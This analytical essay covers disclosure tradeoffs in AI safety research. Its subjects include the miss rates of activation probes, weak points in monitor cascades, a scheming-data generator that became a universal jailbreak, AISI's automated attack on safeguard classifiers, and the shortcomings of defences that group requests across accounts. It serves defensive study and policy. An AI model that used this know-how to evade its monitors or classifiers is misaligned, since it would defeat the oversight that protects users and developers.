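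Siu, Henry and colleagues (2025) also used the geometry of refusal, but for a narrower attack. In *REPIT*, they removed refusal only on chosen topics, so the altered models still looked safe on standard tests. They released their code, citing the precedent of security research, where a detailed account of a weakness helps others build defences. That precedent is an imperfect fit, because nobody can repair models that people have already downloaded. The result is more useful to those who certify models than to those who build them. A model can score well on average across many kinds of harmful request and still fail on one of them, so evaluators need to test the most dangerous topics separately and in depth.

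### What a published detector gives away

An attacker who learns about a probe knows what the defender measures and can look for ways to get harmful help without changing that measurement. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which researchers evaded safety probes while the models still produced harmful output.

An attacker who has both the model and the probe can run them together and see how the probe's score changes as the input changes. For an attacker who can only use the model through an online service, the most useful part of a paper is the list of things the probe misses.

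The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments missed about 2% of harmful requests disguised with already public jailbreaks, 26% of attacks spread over several turns of a conversation, and 42% of requests that another model had reworded to hide their purpose. Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text, missed about 9%, 14% and 21% respectively. Readers can see from these figures that the probe recognises old tricks better than new ones.

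But those figures also limit how much publication can help an attacker. If a single rewording, made without details of the probe's design, gets past it four times in ten, an attacker has little need of the paper. The team had first built a more elaborate attacker, which also worked without those details and revised its wording after each failure, but it did not do significantly better than a single rewording. Published weak points would be more useful against a probe that stopped nearly everything, because trial and error would then be slow. The case for secrecy therefore gets stronger as probes improve, and it is fairly weak for the ones that Kramár and colleagues describe.

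Published figures can also keep developers from overrating a probe. At their strict setting, Alfano and colleagues caught 92% of harmful conversations in their own synthetic data but only 73% of those from real deployment. At a looser setting, the figures were 98% and 93%. A company that tested its probe only on artificial attacks would have greatly overrated it. Of 2,828 harmful conversations at the looser setting, 168 never set off an alarm, and in another 795 the first alarm came only after the first harmful passage, so a service that blocks a conversation at the first alarm would already have let some harmful material through.

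### Looking for the key of a monitor

Cryptographers have long held that a cipher's security should not depend on hiding its design. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key, a short secret that the users can change at will. The Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out the principle in 1883 in two essays on military ciphers, reasoning that an army has to expect the enemy to eventually capture its equipment and manuals.

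The principle works for ciphers because keys are unusually hard to guess and easy to replace. A modern 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, far too many to try, and with a well-designed cipher an attacker can't tell how close a wrong guess was. If a key leaks, its owner can replace it in moments without changing the rest of the system. Applied to AI monitoring, the principle would let a company publish everything about a monitor except some equivalent secret, but it is difficult to find one.

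The alarm threshold is the easiest part to change, but keeping it secret offers little protection. Companies can choose only from a narrow range, because a high threshold misses too much harmful content and a low one interrupts too many innocent users. When Alfano and colleagues raised the allowed false alarm rate from 1% to 5% of harmless conversations, the share of harmful passages they caught rose from 65% to 93%. An attacker can assume that a company's threshold falls somewhere in this range and aim for a score well below it.

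A trained probe is easier to imitate than its length suggests, because its parameters are not random. The one that Alfano and colleagues built is far longer than any cipher key, but two teams that train on similar examples for the same model will get probes that agree on most requests, so an attacker can practise on a substitute. An attacker can also find a rough substitute without training one. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, searched open-weight models for individual neurons (the small units that make up much of a model) that already respond to harmful text. These neurons detected such text better than keyword search, though usually less well than trained classifiers, and steered models about as well as trained methods.

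A company could train many probes and rotate them. Kramár and colleagues trained each of their designs from 100 random starting points and found that the results varied, so it would be easy to build a set of different probes. Rotation would help only if an attack that evades one probe fails against the others, but probes trained on the same examples probably miss many of the same attacks.

A stolen probe is useless to someone who cannot read the model's activations. Companies with closed models already keep the weights secret, and that secrecy also protects the probe.

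Training data is the hardest part for outsiders to reproduce. More than half of the conversations that Alfano and colleagues trained on came from deployment, which outsiders cannot collect. Users' privacy is another reason to withhold such data. But the data would make a poor secret key, because if it leaked, the company could not quickly gather a comparable set with different weaknesses.

A company can often change its mix of monitors, meaning which detectors run, in what order, and what happens after an alarm. Users have trouble working out this mix from the replies they get. A good mix also makes attacks harder. If a probe and a language model each miss 10% of attacks and their errors are independent, both will miss only 1%. If they miss the same attacks, the pair is no better than either alone. Real systems fall somewhere in between, depending partly on how the company saves money. In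 the cheapest arrangement that Kramár and colleagues recommend, the language model reads only the roughly 8% of requests that the probe is unsure about. The language model never sees a request that the probe confidently scores as harmless, so an attacker only needs to get that score from the probe.

Attackers can approximate some of these parts, and defenders cannot easily replace others, so none of them is a key in Kerckhoffs's sense. Secrecy about a monitor still helps, much as a bank's silence about its fraud checks does, because attackers need more attempts, and on a company's own servers each attempt risks exposing the account behind it. The benefit shrinks as attackers learn. It is largest for details that are slow to discover from outside and quick to change, so there is more reason to hide the current mix and settings than the general design.

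Kerckhoffs's principle is still useful as a standard for testing. To find out how much a monitor depends on secrecy, a developer can give the design to a hired attacker and see how much worse the monitor does. Alfano and colleagues did not run this test when they replayed recorded attacks. Without it, neither the company nor its critics can say how much protection would remain after a leak.

### What laboratories publish and hold back

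The designs of production monitors are mostly public. Alfano and colleagues compare their own probe with published ones from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Anthropic's probe applies a single direction to each token and averages the results over recent tokens. Google's passes each activation through a small neural network, scores short stretches of text and keeps the highest score. OpenAI's also uses a small network, then takes a weighted average over the conversation, with older tokens gradually counting for less.

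Developers are less consistent in how much detail they publish. Kramár and colleagues say only that their probes read a layer "from the middle of the model", and they do not say that Google deployed the exact design in the paper. Alfano and colleagues, by contrast, give the layer, the size of each part of the probe, the training settings, the rule for choosing thresholds, and instructions for running the probe in two widely used programs for serving language models. They note that Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, had described a similar system for a different model but had not released the software openly.

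Keeping secret which layer a probe reads protects very little. Only someone with access to the model's internals could use that information, and they could try all the layers themselves. Alfano and colleagues considered only three when they chose theirs. It is more useful to hide the deployed threshold and the examples that the probe still misses, because a customer without that access could use them.

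The example content-safety probe in Khatri's *Undercurrent* contains random or dummy numbers instead of trained ones, so anyone using it has to supply a working detector. This is consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle that a system's design can be public as long as its key stays secret. The documentation also advises operators to disclose what they monitor, for the sake of users' privacy. Operators can do this by naming the kinds of misuse they look for, without giving the settings.

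Anthropic has made a similar division with its tools for reading activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their activation translators to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The trained versions they released are for open models. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, published code and trained tools for a method that shows which concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers, with a public demonstration on an open Qwen model. Outsiders can test and improve these methods without getting a tool trained for Claude.

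In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that tools for translating activations into text were becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The same month, the UK government's AI Security Institute made a similar assessment of the field. Its *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new, with limits that researchers understand poorly.

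For now, this makes openness less risky. If a published weakness lets an attacker past one imperfect monitor, other safeguards remain, and outside researchers may find faults the company has missed. The risk could grow quickly as models write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey notes that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, companies will have to rely more on activations, and each published blind spot will matter more.

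The attacker may also be the model itself. Alfano and colleagues studied people who misuse a model, but left open whether a probe would work against a model that deliberately tries to evade it. Secrecy is harder in that case. A company can keep a threshold from its customers, but a public paper about its monitors can end up in its next model's training data.

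## A tool for training monitors that became a jailbreak

In August 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper's team at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, was working on monitors to detect scheming, in which an AI agent pursues its own goals while deceiving its users. Researchers need examples of scheming to build such a monitor, but real ones are scarce. In an earlier post, *Building black box scheming monitors*, the team wrote that they knew of no public dataset with the serious cases that worried them most, so they had language models invent some.

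*Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting monitors. A language model reads a record of what an agent did, without the agent's private reasoning or activations, and rates how suspicious the record looks from 1 to 10. Barton-Cooper built STRIDE, one of the two programs that supplied the examples. In STRIDE, one model writes a complete record of an agent at work and another judges whether it looks real. The first model revises the record until it passes, usually within three or four rounds. Barton-Cooper planned to release the code, including the prompt that specifies what the first model should write.

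On 9 September he began to wonder whether someone could misuse that prompt. A few hours of changes turned it into a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful request, and within about three days he had confirmed that it worked on three of the four leading models he tried. He ran this test out of curiosity, and no review required it. Without the test, he would probably have published the code as planned.

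### Reporting to companies that had no channel

Barton-Cooper started reporting the jailbreak that month, through official channels when he could find them and otherwise through personal contacts. Because the flaw affected several companies, he had to approach each one separately. Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI developers on safety, had published a survey called *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025). It found that Google's reward programme excluded jailbreaks and that Meta's covered only privacy and security problems, such as extracting training data.

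Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* notes that generative AI may not give the same reply to the same input twice. Staff who fail to reproduce a reported problem therefore can't tell whether the report is wrong or they should keep trying. That is a reasonable worry about a single odd reply, but a weak reason to turn away a universal jailbreak, which staff can check within minutes by trying it on several requests.

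Elon Musk's company xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, tells researchers to email jailbreaks to its AI safety team and promises on its *Trust & Safety* page, "We take every report seriously." In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed the team screenshots of several extremely harmful replies, including redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*.

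Barton-Cooper acknowledges that the company may have acted on the report without telling him. But without a reply, a researcher can't judge when it is safe to publish. A detailed account could give attackers a working method if nobody has read the email, though it would do little harm to the company's users if the flaw has already been fixed.

The two companies with formal programmes for such reports attached conditions. OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* excludes jailbreaks, but the company says it periodically runs private campaigns on particular harms, such as biological risks, and researchers can apply to join them. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) seeks universal jailbreaks and aims to be a central, legitimate channel for reporting those already public. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who runs the AI testing organisation FAR.AI, object that participants in both companies' programmes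 must sign confidentiality agreements. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has fixed, unless it consents to disclosure.

Such a confidentiality agreement is especially awkward when a jailbreak works on several companies' models, because it may not clearly allow a researcher who has told one company to warn another. Anthropic has since opened a reporting channel that doesn't require one, but only for jailbreaks that get one of its models to help with cyberattacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want wider reforms modelled on software security, including an independent body that would alert every affected company. Both have a professional interest in easier reporting, but the companies' own pages support much of what they describe.

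### What he published and withheld

Barton-Cooper published a limited account of the discovery in 2026. He named the general techniques the jailbreak combines and gave results for each model he had tested, along with excerpts from harmful replies with the usable details removed. He withheld the prompt, which he had already given to the affected companies he could reach, and the explanation of how its parts fit together. Affected companies and government AI safety institutes can request a fuller account by stating who they are and why they want it.

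He said this much was safe to publish because other researchers had already documented every technique in the prompt and he had been reporting the flaw since September 2025. He also thought developers and the public should know how exposed current models were. He was still unsure how much detail was safe, and he thought it wrong that an independent researcher had to decide alone.

The separate techniques in the prompt were already public, but the risk came from combining them in a way that worked. Finding a combination that defeats several companies' safeguards took Barton-Cooper hours, even though he started with a prompt that already did much of what he needed. He therefore had a better reason to withhold the prompt than the first one he gave.

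He tested 23 models from seven companies with 179 requests about weapons and cyberattacks, in most cases both with and without extended reasoning before the reply. On the nine most vulnerable models, the jailbreak got full harmful answers to 84–100% of the requests. Nineteen of the 23 models gave at least one such answer. Newer models generally resisted better. Extended reasoning usually helped, although it made some models less safe.

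These figures measure how willing the models were to help more than how useful the help would have been. Another language model scored the answers on how specific and convincing they were, but a specific, convincing answer can still be wrong. A biologist who reviewed some of the biology answers found the instructions sometimes incomplete or scientifically flawed, but judged that they still gave extensive, actionable detail on high-risk topics. Some models also answered a noticeable share of the requests without any jailbreak, often with information they treated as public knowledge.

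The retest showed that the prompt was still dangerous enough to withhold about a year after the discovery. Several of the worst performers were open-weight models, and reporting the problem can't fix existing copies of those. The retest can't show how much the reports achieved. Some companies fixed the problem, but a model may have resisted the prompt because its developer had acted on the report or because its safeguards had improved for other reasons.

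Barton-Cooper recognised that publishing results for each model carried its own risk, because it pointed attackers towards the easiest targets. But it also put pressure on developers by showing customers and governments which of them had not fixed the problem. That pressure matters more when a company has no obligation to answer a report, so there was a good case for naming the models, even though an overall figure would have helped attackers less.

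### What the monitoring paper released

The monitoring paper appeared in March 2026, about six months after Barton-Cooper found that the prompt could become a jailbreak. In the impact statement, the team writes that synthetic examples of scheming could help people study how to evade monitors. The team therefore withheld its examples and shares them selectively with safety researchers who need them. However, an appendix explains how the generator works and includes extracts from its instructions.

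The jailbreak took further work beyond the extracts and remains unpublished. But the impact statement restricts the data without mentioning the generator, which was probably more dangerous because it can produce new material on request. The team had already filtered out examples involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons from the data. The remaining examples were largely of invented agents deceiving invented users, which would give little to someone seeking help with an attack.

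With its *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, took a more open approach by releasing records of agents misbehaving so that others could test monitors on them. It warned that the examples it had prompted were often obvious and might be unrealistic. Releasing these records is easier to defend than releasing a generator, because each record shows what one agent did on one task, and attackers cannot redirect it to another.

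Withholding the generator deprived other researchers of fairly little. Storf and colleagues tested their monitors on 7,500 records of agents working in software test environments, where a program could check whether the agent had carried out a secret harmful task. They scored how well a monitor separated records where the agent had done so from the rest at low false alarm rates, on a scale where random guessing gets 0.1 and a perfect monitor gets 1. The best monitors chosen by comparing 15 prompts on three language models scored 0.853 with one set of invented examples and 0.866 with the other. More elaborate tuning mostly didn't improve the scores.

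The team also tried selecting and refining a monitor on 1,000 separate records from the test environments, without invented examples. That monitor scored 0.81, which the researchers consider comparable. The software for running those environments is open source, and the paper prints several of the best monitoring prompts, so another team could build a similar monitor without STRIDE. That team would find it harder to check why tuning stopped helping. The invented examples may contain quirks that a monitor learns instead of real signs of scheming, and outsiders can't look for those quirks without the examples.

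### Why a research tool can be riskier than the finding

The paper's main finding, that a monitor developed on invented examples also works on more realistic ones, is of very little use to an attacker. The generator is more useful because its makers had to get a model to write material it might normally refuse. A refused prompt produces no data, so researchers keep revising the prompt until the model complies, as someone developing a jailbreak does. Barton-Cooper says that each feature that made his prompt an effective jailbreak was an engineering decision made to get the generator working.

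A good generator also has to handle many different situations, or the monitor will learn to recognise only one. STRIDE's scenarios covered 73 harmful objectives, from manipulating clinical trial data to diverting computing power. This flexibility also makes a tool easier to repurpose.

Other research tools carry similar risks. Safety teams measure how often attacks succeed with a test harness, a program that sends requests to a model and scores the replies. An attacker could use the same program to try thousands of variations of an attack and keep the best. Red-team prompts, which testers write to break a model's safeguards, need even less adaptation because they are already attacks. A paper can report the success rate without releasing the harness or the prompts.

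These tools also help defenders. The UK's AI Security Institute has since built generators similar to STRIDE and used them to test leading models before release. A blanket rule against sharing would have slowed that work, so a team needs a way to decide which parts to share and with whom.

### Checking a tool before release

Barton-Cooper advises researchers to threat-model their tools before publication by working out who could misuse them and how. If a tool is designed to draw out bad behaviour, he suggests asking how many changes would turn it into a working jailbreak.

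The most direct test would be to give the tool to a colleague from outside the project for a day and ask them to get harmful help from several current models. STRIDE would have failed this test in an afternoon. If the colleague doesn't succeed, the result is weaker evidence, since an attacker can spend longer and may know more tricks. The test would still catch the cases where a small change is enough, which are the cases where publication helps unskilled people most.

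If the attempt succeeds, the team should ask whether its published claims depend on the dangerous part. It may be able to release the scoring code and the finished monitor while giving the generator only to vetted researchers. Khatri's *Undercurrent* similarly shipped its example probe without trained numbers. The team should also search the paper's appendices, the sample outputs and the code's version history, where a deleted prompt may survive. It also has a flaw to report, so it needs to decide which companies to tell and how long to wait before publishing.

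The check also has drawbacks. A successful attempt creates a new jailbreak that the team must keep secure. Running the check may also break the rules of the companies whose models the team tests. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that these rules prohibit probing for harmful outputs, and that legal protections for security researchers may not clearly apply to jailbreaks. A small academic group could reasonably hesitate to run such a check without permission.

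### Whether secrecy prevented anything

There is a serious argument that all this care achieved little. The techniques in the prompt had been public for years, and a well-known jailbreaker independently published a similar attack soon after Barton-Cooper found his. FAR.AI combined simple public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of the four leading models it examined. Davies reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that testers at the UK's AI Security Institute jailbroke every leading model they tried. Jailbreaking a model could take as little as ten minutes for harmful requests outside biology, compared with about five hours for biological misuse.

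The argument is largely right about skilled attackers, who could build something similar and would save only a few hours with one more prompt. It is less convincing for people who lack the skill or patience, the group whose demand Nanda had underestimated with the refusal direction. Barton-Cooper's prompt needed no adjustment between models, so using it would have taken almost no skill. Some dangerous groups are also looking for such help. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to troubleshoot weapons and plan attacks.

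Independent discovery limits how long secrecy can last. If two people found similar attacks within months of each other, others probably will too, and some of them won't report what they find. Withholding the prompt gave developers time to strengthen their safeguards before that happened. Some used that time, but others kept releasing new models without fixing the flaw.

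## A government attack study published with parts left out

Barton-Cooper could only guess how much protection he gained by withholding his prompt. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which had more staff and better contacts, faced a similar decision and collected some evidence on how hard its attack was to rebuild. Its paper *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani et al., February 2026) describes an automated search for universal jailbreaks against the safeguard classifiers of Anthropic and OpenAI, the separate models that check requests and replies and block harmful ones.

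### What AISI released and held back

AISI already had a working relationship with both companies. OpenAI says AISI's earlier testing produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, some of which led OpenAI to strengthen its monitoring. Davies and colleagues told both companies about the new attack at least six weeks before publishing. According to *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, AISI's post announcing the study, staff at each company reproduced the attack with AISI's help, and both companies built specific defences against it.

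*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* explains the central idea, outlines the procedure, and includes a mathematical analysis and test results. The team left out the code, the attack strings that worked on the companies' systems, and refinements that make the search faster and more stable. It also withheld the human-written jailbreaks it had used to get past the models' own refusals, which the automated attack does not address. ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted the paper that year despite the omissions.

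Davies and colleagues' impact statement gives three reasons for publishing at all. No single patch can remove the weakness, so anyone who relies on such classifiers needs to know about it. The central idea is natural enough that sophisticated attackers are probably already exploring something similar. The results also point to a better kind of defence, which developers are more likely to build if they know they need it.

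The claim that attackers would soon have had the same idea is the weakest of these. AISI describes the attack as the first automated one to succeed against Anthropic's classifiers, and it took months to develop, which makes the claim harder to believe. It could still be true, because classifiers this strong were fairly new and a criminal who had broken them would not have written a paper about it. But nobody outside criminal groups knows how close they were to finding the attack, and the added risk of publishing depends heavily on that.

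### How long the attack took to rebuild

Researchers who withhold code usually just assume that this will slow attackers. AISI reports that a researcher at a leading company took several weeks to reproduce the attack, even with AISI's help. Davies and colleagues also watched experienced research engineers try to implement the attack from the public paper, and concluded that breaking a real system would take substantial further research. They don't say how many engineers took part, how long they had or how far they got.

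The company researcher could ask the inventors for help, so the figure of "several weeks" mostly shows how hard the attack is to build, not how much delay withholding caused. To measure that delay, AISI would have to give one group the public paper and another the paper plus the code, then compare their times.

Inventing the attack took months and reproducing it with help took weeks, so a person of similar skill who has only the paper would probably need something in between. If so, publishing the idea saved that person some time, but withholding the rest meant they would still need longer than the company researcher's few weeks. Money would not have stopped them, because each of AISI's searches cost only a few hundred dollars to run. The main obstacle was engineering skill, so withholding the engineering details made sense.

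An attacker working alone would have further problems. The companies had exempted AISI's test accounts from bans, whereas an ordinary account that triggered so many blocks would probably be closed. The attacker would also need a separate jailbreak for the model's own refusals, although AISI considers those much easier to find. But a determined group could spend a few months on the work, and one reproduction by one researcher is weak evidence of how quickly the most capable attackers could do it. If even one attacker rebuilds the attack and shares the code, as hobbyists did with abliteration, withholding parts of the study would protect very little.

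AI agents could shorten the work considerably. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used a team of agents to turn 30 published jailbreaks into working programs, in 28 minutes each on average. The programs' success rates were, on average, within six percentage points of the published ones. For eight of the attacks, the agents had no usable code from the original researchers and worked from the text alone. AISI's attack was not among the 30, and most of the published results came from tests on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are older and probably much easier targets than the classifiers AISI broke.

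Fang and colleagues also ran a comparison similar to the one AISI did not run. For five attacks, they had the agents work once from the paper alone and once from the paper and the original code. The average success rate was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it. The code added only about 5 percentage points for two of the attacks, but 49 for one that needed a lot of supporting software. Withholding code therefore seems to matter most for complicated attacks such as AISI's. Even without the code, the agents achieved much of the success rate they reached with it, but they were working from papers that had not been written to make the attacks hard to copy.

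Agents do worse on research papers in general. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) found that leading coding agents struggled to replicate published work, and that recent papers and papers on language models were among the hardest. But each agent had only an hour and one graphics processor, and an attacker could let one run for weeks. AISI's figure dates from before February 2026, and coding agents have improved since. AISI has since tested whether agents can re-create published biological AI tools from limited information. Running the same test on this attack would show how much protection the missing code still gives.

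### Why a patch would not last

If someone reports a single jailbreak prompt, a company can train its classifier to recognise that prompt and close variants. AISI's method produces new prompts, so an attacker can run it again on the retrained classifier. Better training can make the search slower and more expensive, and Davies and colleagues suggest several measures that should do so. But any classifier that learns from examples will misjudge some inputs, and an attacker can keep using an automated search to look for them.

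Anthropic's later tests support this. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (May 2026), Zhu, Wang and colleagues reran the attack on the company's deployed classifiers and called it the strongest universal jailbreak against such safeguards. Anthropic had known about the attack for months by then. It nearly always got past the classifiers and barely reduced the models' accuracy on science questions. Some developers had hoped that elaborate jailbreaks would leave a model too confused to be much help. The researchers scored each exchange separately, however, so their result doesn't show whether account bans or other safeguards would have stopped the search before it succeeded.

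### Looking for patterns across many requests

The search is much easier to notice than the jailbreak it produces, because it takes hundreds of thousands of related requests, many of which the classifier blocks. Davies and colleagues therefore advise companies to look for suspicious patterns across many requests, which they call batch-level monitoring, as well as judging each request separately.

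Banning accounts is the simplest version. Suppose a search needs 700,000 requests, the classifier blocks half of them, and the company closes an account after 100 blocks. The attacker would use up 3,500 accounts, which is a serious nuisance. But some attackers can create accounts in bulk, so the company is better protected if it can also link the accounts to one campaign.

*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies attempts to copy a model by collecting its replies, infers from company reports that existing monitoring probably detects such attacks only in hindsight. Real-time detection is harder because attackers spread their requests over many accounts and locations, but it would be more valuable because the same monitoring could catch both copying and automated jailbreaking.

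*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) presents a real-time system for a related problem, in which attackers split a cyberattack into innocent-looking tasks and give each to a different account. An ordinary monitor first scores each request for suspicion. The system then converts the request into a vector, so that requests with similar content lie close together, and adds it to the nearest group regardless of which account sent it. When a group contains enough suspicious material, a language model reads a selection of its requests together and decides whether they form one attack. This happens rarely enough that about 99% of requests have almost no extra delay.

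In simulated traffic, the system caught divided attacks about 30% earlier than ordinary monitoring, though its advantage shrank as the researchers added more innocent traffic. They also let a team of testers attack it for two months with full access to the design, the kind of test Kerckhoffs's principle calls for. The exercise led to improvements and unexpectedly showed that the system also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variants of the same prompt across accounts.

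Nine months after AISI published its advice, *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence based on this design against AISI's attack. The team included Barton-Cooper and three of the attack's inventors. The defence, which judged groups of similar requests, cut the attack's success rate from 77% to 0% on 35 harmful requests. Attackers who adapted to the defence got past it up to 100% of the time. One adapted attack still succeeded at least 89% of the time when the attacker had to guess which model the defence used to compare requests, so keeping that model secret gave little protection.

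The defence also blocked 3.5% of ordinary requests, compared with 0.35% for a classifier that judged each request alone. On a service with a million innocent requests a day, that would mean 35,000 wrongful blocks instead of 3,500, which few companies would accept. Sabolić and colleagues built their defence from general-purpose models and did not test any company's system, so a specially trained version might do better on both counts. For now, AISI's advice looks sound but incomplete, because monitoring across requests stops the attack as published, but attackers who know about the monitoring can work around at least some versions of it.

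Sabolić and colleagues published their adapted attacks, again without the attack strings. They argue that developers have only just begun to consider this defence and should learn how it fails before they rely on it. This argument is stronger than usual because attackers still have few such systems to exploit.

### Whether a warning would have been enough

The best argument against AISI's decision is that it withheld the easier part. Finding an idea that worked took months, and earlier automated attacks had failed against Anthropic's classifiers. A reader of the paper now knows that success is possible and which approach to take. The remaining work is mostly engineering, which AI agents are getting better at. AISI could instead have announced that it had broken both systems, asked the companies to confirm this, and recommended monitoring across requests. Developers can see why hundreds of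 thousands of similar, frequently blocked requests are suspicious without knowing how an attacker chooses the next one.

Such a warning would have been harder to act on, however, because developers need realistic requests to test whether a monitor would group an attacker's requests together. AISI had disclosed the attack privately only to the two companies it tested, but other companies also protect their models with classifiers. The paper gave these other companies and academic researchers enough detail to start work.

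There is little public evidence so far that outsiders have used the paper this way. The later tests came from Anthropic, which already knew the method, and from a team that included the method's inventors. Brown and colleagues designed their monitor for a different threat. Other companies may have used the paper internally without saying so, but private sharing could have produced most of the known benefits to defenders.

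Withholding the code also has drawbacks. A university group or small company that wants to test its own classifier has to do the same weeks of engineering as an attacker, probably with less motivation. Outsiders also have to trust AISI's account of how hard the attack is to reproduce, and the companies' accounts of their defences. Barton-Cooper and Gleave similarly complain that the confidentiality agreements in companies' bounty programmes leave the public and policymakers unable to judge how serious the risks are or how quickly companies respond.

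In April 2026, AISI found a universal jailbreak for the cyber safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but The Decoder reports that AISI itself could not verify how well the final version worked.

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the US think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), cites that six-hour result as a sign that AISI's technique had begun an era in which jailbreaks are easier to find. The example doesn't show that publication helped attackers, because AISI found the GPT-5.5 jailbreak itself, with all of its unpublished knowledge, and CNAS does not establish that AISI used the February method.

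CNAS also proposes rating jailbreaks partly by "diffusion", meaning how many people can obtain or reproduce them, and distinguishes publishing a technique from publishing a prompt. Anyone can paste a prompt into a chat window, but a specialist still needed weeks to turn AISI's technique into a working attack. Withholding the strings and code keeps the attack away from unskilled users, at least until someone else releases a working version. If that happens, AISI will have little reason to keep its own code from defenders who want to test their systems.

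## What software vulnerability disclosure offers, and where it fails for AI

AISI told two companies about its attack before publishing part of what it knew. This practice comes from software security, where it is called coordinated disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw tells those who can fix it, then publishes after a fix or an agreed period. It suits cases where the product has one maker, a patch closes the hole, and customers install the patch. Jailbreaks of AI models usually fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

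### From report to advisory

The finder first sends the vendor (the company or volunteers who maintain the software) a report that explains the flaw and how to reproduce it. The vendor triages the report, checking that the flaw is real and deciding how urgent it is, then writes a patch. The finder stays quiet until the patch is out or a deadline passes. Finally, the vendor, the finder or a coordinator publishes an advisory, a notice that lists the affected products and what users should do.

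Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* gives a timetable for flaws the company finds in other people's software, starting with reports made in January 2027. For a serious flaw reported on 4 January, Anthropic aims to go to an outside coordinator if the maintainer hasn't replied by 19 January. The deadline is 3 February, though a maintainer who is making progress may get until 17 February. If a patch comes out early, on 24 January, Anthropic can announce the flaw then but would generally withhold the full technical details until 23 February to give users time to install the patch. For a flaw that attackers are already using, the target is seven days.

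Serious flaws reported before 2027 have a 90-day deadline instead of a 30-day one. A shorter deadline makes sense if AI tools also help attackers find the same flaws sooner, but it is hard on volunteer maintainers. Anthropic says that a person will check each report, and that it will suggest fixes where it can and avoid sending projects more reports than they can handle.

### How the deadline came about

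In November 1988 the Morris worm, a self-spreading program, disabled thousands of computers, a noticeable share of the internet at the time. The US Defense Department's research agency responded by funding the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which gave people one place to report security problems. CERT/CC passed reports to vendors and normally published nothing until a fix was ready.

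Without a deadline, vendors could take as long as they liked to fix a flaw. Some system administrators suspected that criminals already knew about the flaws that CERT/CC was keeping from everyone else. From 1993 many of them used Bugtraq, a mailing list where people posted flaws in full, often with working attack code. Supporters of this "full disclosure" argued that it embarrassed vendors into acting and let administrators protect themselves in the meantime. But it also gave every subscriber the means to attack. In 2001, after a run of damaging worms, Scott Culp of Microsoft called the practice "information anarchy". By then CERT/CC had adopted a compromise policy of publishing flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not the vendor had a patch.

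Google's Project Zero, a team that has hunted for flaws in widely used software since 2014, made a 90-day disclosure deadline familiar across the industry and applied it to Google's own products too. In 2021 it added a 30-day gap between the release of a patch and the publication of technical details. In July 2025 it began a trial in which it announces the vendor, the product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw, but nothing about how the flaw works. Many products contain software from other suppliers, and a supplier's fix doesn't protect users until the makers of those products adopt it. With early notice, those makers know to expect a fix. Attackers also learn which product to look at, but Project Zero judged that this would be of little help to them.

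Researchers have tested the arguments for and against disclosure. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, estimated that disclosure made a vendor about two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, found that attacks on fully disclosed flaws started earlier and reached more targets than attacks on flaws disclosed in a limited way, though the total volume of attacks was about the same. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) found that patching a flaw nobody had published also caused a spike in attacks, presumably because attackers compared the old and new versions to see what had changed.

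Disclosure therefore speeds up both patches and attacks. With a deadline, the threat of publication pushes the vendor to act while most attackers still don't know about the flaw. The tradeoff is worthwhile as long as the vendor can produce a patch and users install it.

### Hosted models, downloaded models and shared flaws

This bargain suits a model on a company's own servers better than it suits most software. Users have nothing to install, so attackers can't study a patch and then target people who don't have it yet.

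The bargain fails for downloaded models, such as the ones that hobbyists abliterated. Waiting 90 days doesn't protect anyone who holds an old copy, and only developers preparing their next release can use the time. *Policy Pulse*, a newsletter on disclosure policy, argued in its May 2026 issue that programmes for receiving reports must now account for capable open models and the altered versions that nobody controls.

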